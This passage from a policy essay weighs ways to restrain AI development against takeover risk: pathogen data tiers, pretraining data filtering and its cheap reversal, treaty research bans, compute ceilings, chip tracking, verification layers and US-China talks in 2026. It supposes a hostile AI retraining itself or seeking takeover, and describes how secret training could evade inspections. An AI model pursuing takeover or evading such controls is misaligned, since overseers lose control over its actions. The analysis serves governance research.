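American rules on release also do not apply to models that foreign companies publish. The Republican chairs of two House committees reported on 20 November that startups and large companies in the United States are adopting Chinese open-weight models because the models are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, November 2026) lists Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the examples.

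The chairs treat this as a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They worry mainly about dependence on China. For limits meant to prevent a takeover, the developer's nationality matters less than the public release of the weights. If a licensing law held back an American model but a foreign company published one of similar ability a few months later, the law would only have delayed access. A delay can still be valuable if defenders use it, as Glasswing's partners were meant to. Delay would help much less against an AI that might attempt a takeover whenever someone first ran it without precautions.

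The chairs recommend keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. That would protect some important systems, but everyone else could still run the copies they already have. The chairs also want the United States to develop its own open models, which would reduce dependence on China but would also mean releasing more weights that cannot be recalled.

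## Data and research: limiting what is needed to build a dangerous model

Nobody can take back model weights once they are published, and the same is true of the data and methods used to build a model. Anyone with a dataset can copy it for free, and the copy needs no special building or power supply that might reveal it. Methods are even harder to contain, because a researcher can remember one and use it at a new employer, and someone else may discover it independently.

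Producing new data and methods takes money and skill. For example, scientists need a laboratory and training to measure how mutations change a virus. A limit is therefore most likely to work if it applies before the data or method exists, or at least before anyone publishes it.

### Tiers of access to pathogen data

The clearest proposals on data concern biology. Biological AI models learn from genetic sequences and laboratory measurements rather than ordinary text. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), they cannot recognize a user's intent or refuse a request, so preventing misuse depends mostly on controls outside the model.

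*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), which sort data by how much it would probably help an AI system learn to design a more dangerous pathogen.

| Level | Data | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Nearly all biological data | None required |
| BDL-1 | Genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants or fungi | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
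| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, survive outside a host or escape detection | Proof of identity |
| BDL-3 | What makes human viruses spread, cause severe disease or resist immunity and treatment | Approval of each use |
| BDL-4 | Variants of potential pandemic viruses that are worse than the natural ones | Screening in advance |

Researchers would work with data from the top two levels inside a "trusted research environment". They would send their code to a secure computer that holds the data, and only results that passed a check could leave. The weights of models trained on the most hazardous data would have to stay inside.

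An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the detailed rules, which would apply to private laboratories as well as government-funded ones. Scientists would have a guaranteed timeline for decisions and a right of appeal.

The proposal covers only newly created data, so the many viral sequences already in public databases would stay there. It also depends on other countries adopting similar rules, since a dataset published in one country is available in all of them. The tiers also may not restrict the right data. They are based on the assumption that a model needs laboratory measurements to predict how dangerous a virus is, but Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models predict viral fitness from sequences alone.

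The tier definitions also need more precise wording. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise existing American policy as too vague because it relies on scientists to judge whether a dangerous result is "reasonably anticipated", but their own definitions use the same phrase. They expect the board to replace it with specific lists of viruses and data types.

### Removing data before training

A developer can also filter dangerous material out of the training data so the model never learns it. Filtering is most useful for open-weight models, because anyone with the weights can undo, with little effort, refusals the developer added after training.

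O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested filtering by training several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. Their strictest filter removed every document that contained two or more terms from a list associated with biological threats, or 8% to 9% of the documents in the main training stage. A gentler version used a second AI model in the last stage to keep some harmless documents that contained such terms. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

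The researchers then gave the models multiple-choice questions on biology that is relevant to weapons but harmless in itself. They first had to repair the test, because always choosing the longest answer gave a score of 46%. In one repaired version, where a model judges each answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

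Researchers tested whether an attacker could restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models further on the kind of text that had been removed. Earlier safeguards had failed within a few hundred steps of such training, but the filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. They could still use dangerous information supplied to them, however, and did well when given a scientific abstract containing the answer. A second safeguard, which scrambles a model's processing of harmful text, blocked this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that combined further training with supplied text.

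In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights. The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered one trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. Removing whole documents was equivalent to cutting compute by a factor of only about 30. Filtering became more effective as the models grew, which is encouraging for frontier models, although these are far larger than any tested.

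However, filtering can be cheap to reverse. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained biological models of up to 3 billion weights on data with and without viral proteins. As the models grew, the filtered ones gained only about a third as much skill at predicting the effects of viral mutations as the unfiltered ones, but improved just as much on other proteins. Further training on the missing proteins then restored almost all of the lost ability. For the largest model, this cost less than $80 and took roughly 0.4% of the computation used to train it. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100.

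Both figures assume that the attacker already has the right data. This is reasonable for viral proteins, because most of the sequences are public, but it may not be for other dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues note that the dataset and test questions they used cost more than $200,000 to create, and suspect that truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble. Filtering therefore protects a model only as long as attackers cannot get the data the developer removed, which is a good argument for combining filtering with access tiers. Maiwald and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They also found that a model trained without data on one family of viruses learned little about it from the others, so withholding data on a few families might work.

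*BioTIER* (2026) introduces a test of whether models refuse dangerous biology questions. It recommends removing some material before training and giving verified scientists access to other material under their institutions' oversight. But no one has yet systematically deployed the identity checks this access requires for AI biosecurity.

### Whether data limits bear on takeover

These experiments all concern misuse, in which a person gets a model's help to make a weapon. None measured whether filtering makes a model less able or less inclined to take over.

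A data limit might still keep a hostile AI from developing biological weapons. This could matter if Barten and Martin are right that winning in a single domain could be enough for a takeover, and if biology is such a domain. But an AI capable of a takeover could presumably find the missing information in published papers, as the filtered models' success with supplied abstracts suggests, or pay $80 to retrain a copy of itself. Keeping data unpublished in a secure environment would be a better barrier, as long as the AI could not break in.

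Models learn most of the other abilities useful for a takeover, such as programming, planning and persuasion, from ordinary code and text, so a developer could not filter these abilities out without also removing much of what customers pay for. Filtering also seems poorly suited to changing what a model is inclined to do. O'Brien and colleagues cite studies in which removing toxic text sometimes made models easier to push into bad behaviour. They suggest that filtering works for precise facts, which appear in few documents, but not for general tendencies. If this hypothesis is right, removing stories about deceitful machines would not reliably make a model honest.

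A broader limit on data, covering what is needed for general ability, would address takeover more directly. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, calculate that the advantage from extra compute eventually shrinks when everyone trains on the same data. Exclusive data might then determine who leads, and withholding it would restrict developers more effectively. But they are unsure whether this holds for models that learn by trial and error or from AI-generated data. If a developer with enough chips can generate its own training data, it doesn't need anyone else's, so limiting its data would require limiting its compute.

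### What the treaty drafts would ban

Limits on research address the risk of AI takeover more directly than limits on pathogen data because they target methods that make AI generally more capable. Scher and colleagues argue that without limits on research, better algorithms would keep reducing the number of chips needed to build a dangerous model, so a cap on training would gradually stop working.

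Their treaty is a later version of *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which appeared on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its drafters call it illustrative and say they are not policymakers. The research ban in Article VIII of the earlier draft is noticeably broader.

| Research on | Earlier draft | Scher and colleagues' draft |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods | Any improvement to frontier methods that makes models more capable or AI more efficient | Improvements that significantly advance general-purpose AI towards superintelligence or dramatically reduce the compute it needs |
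| Training outside large data centres | Methods for many scattered sites or consumer hardware | Methods that would allow superintelligence outside monitored sites or evade the treaty's limits |
| Other approaches to AI | Everything beyond machine learning | Only what would materially advance towards superintelligence or undermine verification |
| AI chips | Better designs and manufacturing | The same |

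The later draft also explicitly permits research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis and drug discovery, as long as it does not advance general abilities towards superintelligence.

An international office would divide the restricted work into "controlled" research, which governments would monitor, and "prohibited" research, which they would have to prevent and could not fund, teach or publish. The office could revise these categories as the field changed. It would need this power because nobody can list future discoveries in advance, but a revision might make a researcher's lawful project a crime.

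### Tracking the researchers

Ideas are harder to track than chips, but fairly few people have the relevant skills. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. The makers of chips and chipmaking equipment employ around a million people, so Scher and colleagues suggest monitoring those companies instead of their individual employees.

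Under the treaty, officials from the United States and China would interview researchers who had worked on restricted topics or now worked on related ones, possibly with an observer from the researcher's own government. They would also track where these researchers were employed and place auditors inside high-risk organisations. *Article IX* of the earlier draft would also have required monitoring the researchers' whereabouts. Whistleblowers could receive asylum. Inspectors would also check that training runs large enough to need approval used only approved methods, because an unfamiliar algorithm would suggest that somebody had done banned research.

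In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) see no technological obstacle to tracking key people, but they judge that defining the banned research and monitoring researchers' computer activity would each take significant further work. This seems right, since it is much easier to check someone's employment record than to determine the purpose of an experiment. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher acknowledges that benign AI activity is hard to distinguish from dangerous activity.

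Secret state programmes are the hardest to rule out. Barnett points out that a government unwilling to let inspectors into its military data centres may be just as unwilling to open its classified research. Even if it had nothing to hide, its rivals could not confirm this, and their suspicion alone could lead them to start their own programmes. Researchers could also move to a country that refuses to cooperate.

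A large programme would probably attract attention, because well-known scientists would stop publishing and thousands of chips would have to be housed somewhere. Scher and colleagues admit that a small one might go unnoticed. A few people exploring a different approach to AI on ordinary computers would leave little for an intelligence agency to find.

Tracking people also becomes less useful as AI systems do more of the research. A government could then run a secret programme with few scientists, and a rival could not trust what a model said in an interview about its past work. Barnett and colleagues list a partial solution, in which developers add a ban on accelerating AI research to the rules that govern a model's behaviour. But a state that held the weights could train the model to ignore the ban.

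### Existing legal limits on research

Governments have restricted dangerous research before. Scher and colleagues cite several precedents, mostly American:

- The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone creates it, even in a private laboratory. Lawyers call this the "born secret" doctrine.
- The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets agencies forbid inventors to publish or even use inventions that affect national security. Officials have issued hundreds of such orders on cryptography patents.
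- Arms export rules restricted the spread of cryptography until 1996.
- At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists agreed to voluntary guidelines that ruled out certain experiments with recombinant DNA, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous organisms.

There are several precedents, but they offer less support than they seem to. The first three are selective limits, as defined earlier. They mostly control who may know or use something, and the American government continued to develop nuclear weapons and codes itself. The treaty would stop the research everywhere, including in the governments that enforced it. Asilomar is closer to the treaty because the scientists agreed not to do certain experiments at all, but the list was short and the dangerous organisms were easy to name.

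The nuclear rule's legality is also uncertain. In 1979 the US government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an account of how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case as moot before the Supreme Court could decide whether the "born secret" doctrine violated the right to free speech. A ban on publishing AI algorithms would probably face the same challenge, and far more people publish on AI than on hydrogen bombs.

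Another precedent is the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, which paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work so that they would have less reason to sell their skills. A similar fund could support AI researchers whose work a treaty had banned, though it would have to compete with very high salaries.

### Objections from free inquiry and enforceability

People defend free inquiry both as a right and for its results. Bloomfield and colleagues want controls on some data, but they warn governments to use them cautiously because open data speeds up discovery and lets scientists check one another's work. Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but they argue that the danger is exceptional and that a ban can be narrow, with little effect outside AI. They concede that it may have to be fairly broad within AI. A method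 that trains a medical model with a tenth of the compute would probably do the same for a general one, so an exemption for applications may protect less research than it appears to.

Alignment research could suffer too. Carlsmith warns that the strictest forms of restraint can prevent the research they are supposed to allow time for. For example, training one of the models in the *Deep Ignorance* experiment took about 2 × 10^22 arithmetic operations, by the usual rule of six per weight for each token. That is enough to require official approval under the treaty's separate rules on training, even though the purpose was to make models safer. Approval might come quickly, but it would depend on officials who could tell safety research from work that makes AI more capable, and some projects are both.

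Scher and colleagues answer the objection that a ban would be unenforceable by arguing that it doesn't have to catch everyone. Most researchers want to obey the law and have a steady job, so ending public funding and publication would discourage many of them without any surveillance. It would also slow those who carried on in secret, because they could no longer build on a constant supply of published results. This is a good reason to expect a ban to slow progress, but it doesn't show that a ban would stop a determined state.

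Some proposals require only that research slow down. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, partly by slowing research, and accepts that people cannot prevent it forever. Christiano proposes a more modest measure, a pause of some months in work on training algorithms, but it would not restrict researchers outside the participating companies.

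## Ceilings on training that bind everyone

The most ambitious proposals would forbid every developer in every country from training a model with more than a fixed amount of compute. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but they use compute as a proxy because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

### How much compute a model takes

Regulators measure training compute in FLOP (floating-point operations), where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on numbers. Training a language model takes roughly six FLOP per weight for every token of text. About two of the six go on running the text through the model, and the other four on working out how to adjust the weights. This gives a rule of thumb:

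training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

Training a model with 400 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. If a model uses only some of its weights for each token, only the weights in use count.

Nvidia's H100 can perform almost 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, but it is often idle while data reaches it, so 4 × 10^14 is a more realistic rate. Over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, one chip would perform about 3.5 × 10^21 operations. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 29,000 chips for 100 days. A developer with a tenth as many chips could do the same work in 1,000 days, so a limit on the size of data centres slows a project without capping the total computation it can eventually use for training.

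Some laws already use compute thresholds, but only to decide which developers have extra duties, whereas a ceiling would forbid the training itself. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk, and its developer must evaluate it and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 applies to models above 10^26 FLOP. The example model would cross the European threshold but not the Californian one, and its developer could lawfully train it in either place.

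### Where Scher and colleagues would set the ceiling

The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose has two main thresholds, both far below those in existing law.

| Training compute | What applies | For scale |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | Treaty: no approval needed | About a week on 16 H100s |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Treaty: approval and monitoring | Up to two years on 16 H100s |
| Above 10^24 | Treaty: forbidden | DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 |
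| Above 10^25 | EU law: extra duties | The example model took 3.6 × 10^25 |
| Above 10^26 | California law: extra duties | 29,000 chips for 100 days |

The times for 16 H100s assume faster 8-bit arithmetic, at half the chips' peak speed.

By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the proposed ceiling. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and guessing too high could be disastrous. They also wanted a margin in case algorithms improve.

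The treaty would let people keep using existing models, but it would cap any additional training of an existing model at 10^23 FLOP. Many of these models have open weights, so without a cap someone could make an old model more dangerous by training it further.

A developer planning a run between the two main thresholds would first have to give its code, data and compute estimate to a new international agency, the Coalition Technical Body. An American inspector and a Chinese inspector at the site would then both have to approve the run in writing. The agency could pause the run later if the model showed worrying abilities. It could also allow larger runs for purposes it judged safe, such as medical technology or safety evaluations.

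These rules would give the United States and China great power over each other and everyone else. Either country's inspector could block a mid-sized training run in Paris or Bangalore. The two countries would be the founding members of the Executive Council, which would oversee the agency and act only by consensus. The agency's head could tighten a threshold immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

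### Moving the chips into monitored buildings

Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each government would have to find every cluster of chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents, move it into a declared facility and register it. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Moving the chips would not change who owned them. A data centre with more than 10,000 chips could usually stay where it was and admit inspectors, while a university with 100 might have to send them to a larger site and use them remotely. Governments would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips.

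The limit of 16 follows from the thresholds. A cluster of that size would have to run continuously for about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so cheating is impractical unless developers get better at training one model across many small clusters.

Finding the chips is harder than choosing the limit. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could easily locate a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. At the rate used earlier, 1,000 hidden chips would reach the ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in about a month. Many of the chips smuggled into China went to buyers in batches of roughly 1,000.

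The same 1,000 chips would need about eight years to reach 10^26 FLOP. Inspectors could therefore rule out secret training runs as large as the biggest recent ones much more confidently than they could rule out smaller violations of the treaty's limit. Whether that is enough depends on how dangerous a model trained with 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP could become as algorithms improve.

For smaller clusters, the treaty would have governments require owners to report their chips. Governments would then check these reports against several years of sales records and interview the technicians who build data centres. Scher and colleagues reject the easier option of tracking only new chips, because existing chips could be used in a secret project.

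### Tracking new chips and watching how people use them

Inspectors would follow each new AI chip from the factory to a declared data centre, and production would stop at any factory they could not monitor. Members could normally sell chips to each other, but sales of chipmaking equipment would need the council's unanimous consent, because a chip is useful for only a few years while a factory can keep producing chips long after its owner leaves the treaty. Countries outside the treaty could buy neither chips nor equipment, which would give them a reason to join.

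Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, but China would probably not accept it as a member state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying an arrangement from nuclear arms control. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency under an agreement that also includes the United States.

Inspectors inside the data centres would have to distinguish training from inference, which would remain legal. They could use cameras, power meters and records of what the chips were doing, and rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results matched. Connecting the chips with slow cables might also help. Chips exchange far more data in training than in inference, so they could still run a model but would be hard to train one on. If inspectors still couldn't tell what a group of chips was doing, its owner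 would have to switch it off.

Allowing inference is safe only if the existing models are safe. Barnett explains that a treaty ordering a developer to delete a dangerous model would not be enough, because even an honest government could not prove to a rival that every copy was gone. Ordinary training puts copies of the weights on many chips and saves many intermediate versions, and the developer could have taken a copy before inspectors arrived. If a dangerous model already existed, inspectors would therefore have to monitor inference, including on clusters of only a few chips.

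Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that it was not obvious that running existing models could substantially advance the creation of superintelligence. Developers have since released much more capable models, including Mythos. If some of today's models can do serious AI research, a treaty that limited only training would still let people use them to help develop superintelligence. Governments would then have to restrict the use of existing models too, which would burden ordinary users much more than limits on training alone.

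### Inspections, sanctions and force

A member that suspected a violation would first ask the other government to explain. That government would have 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to answer it. The council could then order a challenge inspection, which is a visit at short notice to a suspected site. The host would have to open the site within 24 hours, and officials could watch it in the meantime and search anyone who left. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year.

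A serious weakness of this procedure is that inspections would be least dependable against the United States and China, the two countries best able to cheat. A challenge inspection needs the council's consensus, and both countries sit on the council, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. A veto would look suspicious, and each country could still watch the other with satellites and spies.

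The penalties for a confirmed violation would start with closer monitoring, the surrender of chips, and sanctions. If a country or company still seemed to be working towards superintelligence, any member could take "Protective Actions", even against countries outside the treaty. These include cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. The attacker would have to state publicly what it was targeting and what would make it stop, and it could not use the threat as a pretext to seize territory or overthrow a government. The other members would promise not to retaliate.

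Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet cyberweapon, which destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. They argue that spelling out the threat makes it a better deterrent. But Iran had no nuclear weapons. The United States and China do, and it is hard to believe that either would honour a promise not to respond to a strike on its data centres. The threat of force is much more credible against smaller countries, so the two largest developers would keep to the ceiling mainly because they saw it as in their own interest.

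A country could leave after 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. A government that wanted to leave to build superintelligence would not willingly do this. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite the sanctions that followed. Scher and colleagues mention stronger safeguards that their draft does not require, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's chips. The switches would make leaving harder, but would also let each government cripple the other's economy in an unrelated dispute.

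### Restricting a kind of AI, or threatening sabotage

Other proposals for restraining everyone rely less on a low ceiling. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), as Carlsmith summarises it, the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes that developers give up AI that is at once general, autonomous and highly capable, and build "tool AI" instead. A system that excelled at designing drugs but could do little else would be acceptable, and a general assistant that could not act on its own might be too.

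Giving up only autonomous general systems would preserve more of the benefits of AI than halting almost all large training runs, and so might win more support. But inspectors would need some test besides the amount of compute in a training run, because they can't tell from compute how autonomous the model will be, and people can turn a model that only answers questions into an agent by connecting it to other software. Carlsmith also suspects that giving up these systems would sacrifice more of those benefits than Aguirre hopes.

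In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a way to limit AI development without a treaty. They expect that a country could sabotage a rival's dangerous bid for superintelligence, and that fear of sabotage would discourage anyone from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war. Carlsmith sees a serious advantage in not needing an agreement, since the threat arises from rivalry that already exists.

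Carlsmith nevertheless finds the arrangement "dangerously unstable", partly because it stops working if one country learns to defend its data centres. Each side would also have to guess how far the other had got, and a wrong guess could start a war or allow a project to finish. Inspectors would reduce both risks by giving governments reliable information. The treaty's Protective Actions keep the threat of sabotage but add an agreed line and a procedure to follow before using it, so the two proposals are more alike than they appear.

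Carlsmith describes a proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in which a coalition of democracies, presumably led by the United States, would use rewards and pressure to bring other countries into a global system for governing AI. The coalition would not need China's consent at the start, but it would have to stay ahead in AI, which gives its members a reason to keep developing it quickly until the others join.

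### Six ways to check on a rival

Inspectors have to check compliance without exposing military secrets or letting anyone copy a model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed study of the problem, divides it into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that declared work on known chips is what its owner says it is, and that no undeclared work is taking place in known or hidden data centres.

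Baker and colleagues, several of whom work at the research organisation RAND, interviewed 18 experts and described six "layers" of verification. Each layer could in principle provide evidence of compliance on its own, so anyone cheating would have to defeat all six.

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Features built into chips | The chip keeps a secure record of what it has done | Inspectors may not trust the chip's maker |
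| Network taps | Devices that both sides have examined intercept data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analogue sensors | Power meters and similar devices estimate total activity, and inspectors rerun part of the declared work | Engineers have not solved some of the technical problems |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations in return for protection | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
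| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Each country uses its own spies, satellites and intercepted signals | Other countries may not believe the findings |

Sensors could help inspectors check a data centre's work without its owner giving away a model. Suppose the owner reports that the data centre spent a month running an old model. Inspectors could repeat a small, random part of the work on a secure computer that both sides trusted, to see whether the results matched those recorded. They could then use the power meters to estimate how much computing the chips had done in total. If the declared work accounted for only 70% of that total, the owner would have to explain the rest.

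The three layers that depend on people need little preparation, and governments have used all of them in arms control. The three technical layers are not ready. Baker and colleagues found a plausible solution to every obstacle they identified, but they expect that a determined state could evade the technical checks until much more research and testing is done. For example, nobody has yet shown how to detect code and data designed to make a false declaration look true. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that fully secure monitoring features for chips would take two to five years to develop, although weaker versions might be available within months.

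Until then, inspectors would have to be in the buildings. This would be intrusive, but Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted invasive monitoring of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep mutual distrust. The IAEA also watches civilian nuclear facilities around the world with more than 1,400 cameras. Chips would be harder to inspect than missiles, which an inspector can count by sight, because a rack of chips looks the same whether it is answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model.

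The six layers also don't cover every training run that would exceed the ceiling Scher and colleagues want, because Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. At the rate used earlier, even 2,000 chips running for two months would perform about 4 × 10^24 operations, four times the treaty's limit. Governments would have to choose between a strict limit that some developers could secretly break and a looser one, such as 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, that would be much easier to verify but would permit more capable models.

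### Whether rivals would hold back

Scher and colleagues accept that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in 2025 to sign an agreement capping training. Many people assume that no two rivals ever would, because they see the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by racing whatever the other does. Carlsmith argues that AI may be different, because a country that wins the race might be destroyed by what it builds.

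In Carlsmith's example, if a country builds superintelligence first, the risk of human extinction is 50%, and if humanity survives, that country shapes the world that follows. If its rival builds it first, the risk is 60%, and the rival shapes that world. If both hold back, the eventual risk falls to 10%, and the resulting world is somewhere between the ones the two countries would have shaped.

Suppose each country values extinction at 0, a world it leads at 100, a world its rival leads at 40, and the world in between at 70. These values are illustrative and do not come from Carlsmith. Suppose also that each country has an even chance of winning if both race, and that both see the risks the same way.

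- If both hold back, each can expect 0.9 × 70 = 63.
- A country that races alone can expect 0.5 × 100 = 50.
- A country that holds back while its rival races can expect 0.4 × 40 = 16.
- If both race, each has an even chance of 50 or 16, an average of 33.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 63 | 16 |
| **Race** | 50 | 33 |

If its rival holds back, a country gets 63 by holding back too and 50 by racing. Mutual restraint is therefore stable, even without penalties. But a mutual race is also stable, because a country that stopped alone would fall from 33 to 16. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a hare if they doubt the others. With these values, a country should hold back only if it thinks there is at least a 57% chance that its rival will do the same.

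Verification matters here even though neither side wants to cheat. A government will race if it is 40% sure that its rival will cooperate, but not if inspections have raised its confidence to 80%. Carlsmith warns that pessimism can be self-fulfilling, since a government that announces its rival will never cooperate gives the rival a reason not to.

Restraint is much more fragile if the two governments disagree about the danger. With the same values, a country that puts its own risk of causing extinction below 37% will race even if its rival holds back. Suppose one government trusts its engineers and puts the risk at 10%. It expects 90 from racing alone and about 53 from racing against its rival, so it races in either case. Even if the rival sees the danger clearly, it now expects 33 from racing and 16 from holding back, so it races too.

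A treaty could still help in that situation, because the optimistic government would prefer mutual restraint, with a payoff of 63, to a mutual race, with a payoff of 53. But it would get 90 if it signed and then cheated without getting caught, so the treaty would need effective verification and penalties. If getting caught would reduce its payoff to 30, the government would comply only if it thought the chance of getting caught was above 45%.

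No inspection regime would persuade a government to sign if it saw no danger and expected to win. If it put its chance of winning at 70%, it would value a race at 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 40 = 82, and mutual restraint at only 70. Carlsmith acknowledges this case, in which false beliefs make the situation worse than either a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma.

Hostility can have a similar effect even when both governments agree about the danger. If each thought a world led by its rival was as bad as extinction, and the world in between was worth 50, holding back together would be worth 45, while racing alone would be worth 50. In this example, each country would keep holding back only if it valued a world led by the other at more than about 11. The numbers are invented, but the example suggests that a safety treaty depends partly on ordinary diplomacy, which can make a rival's success less frightening.

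### What the United States and China discussed in 2026

The United States and China made some progress on AI in the autumn of 2026, but they announced nothing about a ceiling on training. Xi Jinping urged safeguards on AI at the White House on 24 September, while Donald Trump resisted new curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

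It did produce two smaller commitments. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes matching statements from the White House and China's State Council announcing a regular dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a communication channel for AI incidents. The dialogue's official name in the American statement is the Super Intelligence Dialogue. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so the name does not mean that the dialogue covers only systems smarter than people. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, although analysts thought the new working groups might keep disputes from escalating.

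The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, and Xi again called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations on its own. But Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how this would work.

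The agreement on military decisions covers how armies use AI, and would allow either country to train a model of any size. An AI attempting a takeover would also not wait for an order to launch a strike. The incident channel is more relevant, though mainly after something has gone wrong, because a government that lost control of a system, or suspected its rival had, would need to reach the other side quickly.

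Scher and colleagues describe a gradual path to their treaty. In the first stage, the two countries would jointly renounce certain uses of AI, including first use of AI cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. In the second, they would open secure channels, confidentially describe their most consequential systems to each other every year, and give notice of large training runs. They would negotiate a ceiling and test ways to monitor chips only in the third stage. The talks have so far yielded about one item from each of the first two stages. Notice of large training runs might be the most useful next step, because it would give both governments practice in measuring and declaring compute without limiting anyone.

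The main obstacle is that the American government still wants to win. Bessent said that American companies needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That same week, the Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to chips. As in the example, a government that expects to win and doubts the danger is the hardest to persuade. Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would give up America's lead. Xi's repeated calls for human control are more encouraging, but China risks little by making them, since a halt would most hurt the country in the lead. Neither leader has publicly offered to limit his own country's training.

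Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. The unfinished business AsiaOne lists for that meeting is about tariffs.

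## How quickly limits wear out

A limit on training compute becomes weaker every year even if everyone obeys it, because developers keep finding ways to build equally capable models with less compute. This trend is usually called algorithmic progress, though better training data also contributes to it. It also weakens limits on chips, since a country or company with few chips can eventually build models that once required many.

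### The catch-up formula

Suppose a rival has a share *s* of the leader's training compute, the leader stands still, and the compute needed for a given level of ability halves every *H* months. The rival draws level once enough halvings have passed to cancel its disadvantage:

months to catch up = *H* × log2(1/*s*)

A rival with an eighth of the leader's compute can catch up once the compute needed has halved three times, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute catches up in 27 months, and one with a hundredth in 53. Barnett cites a much wider range of estimates, in which the compute needed falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A rival with a tenth of the compute would then need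 between 7 and 25 months.

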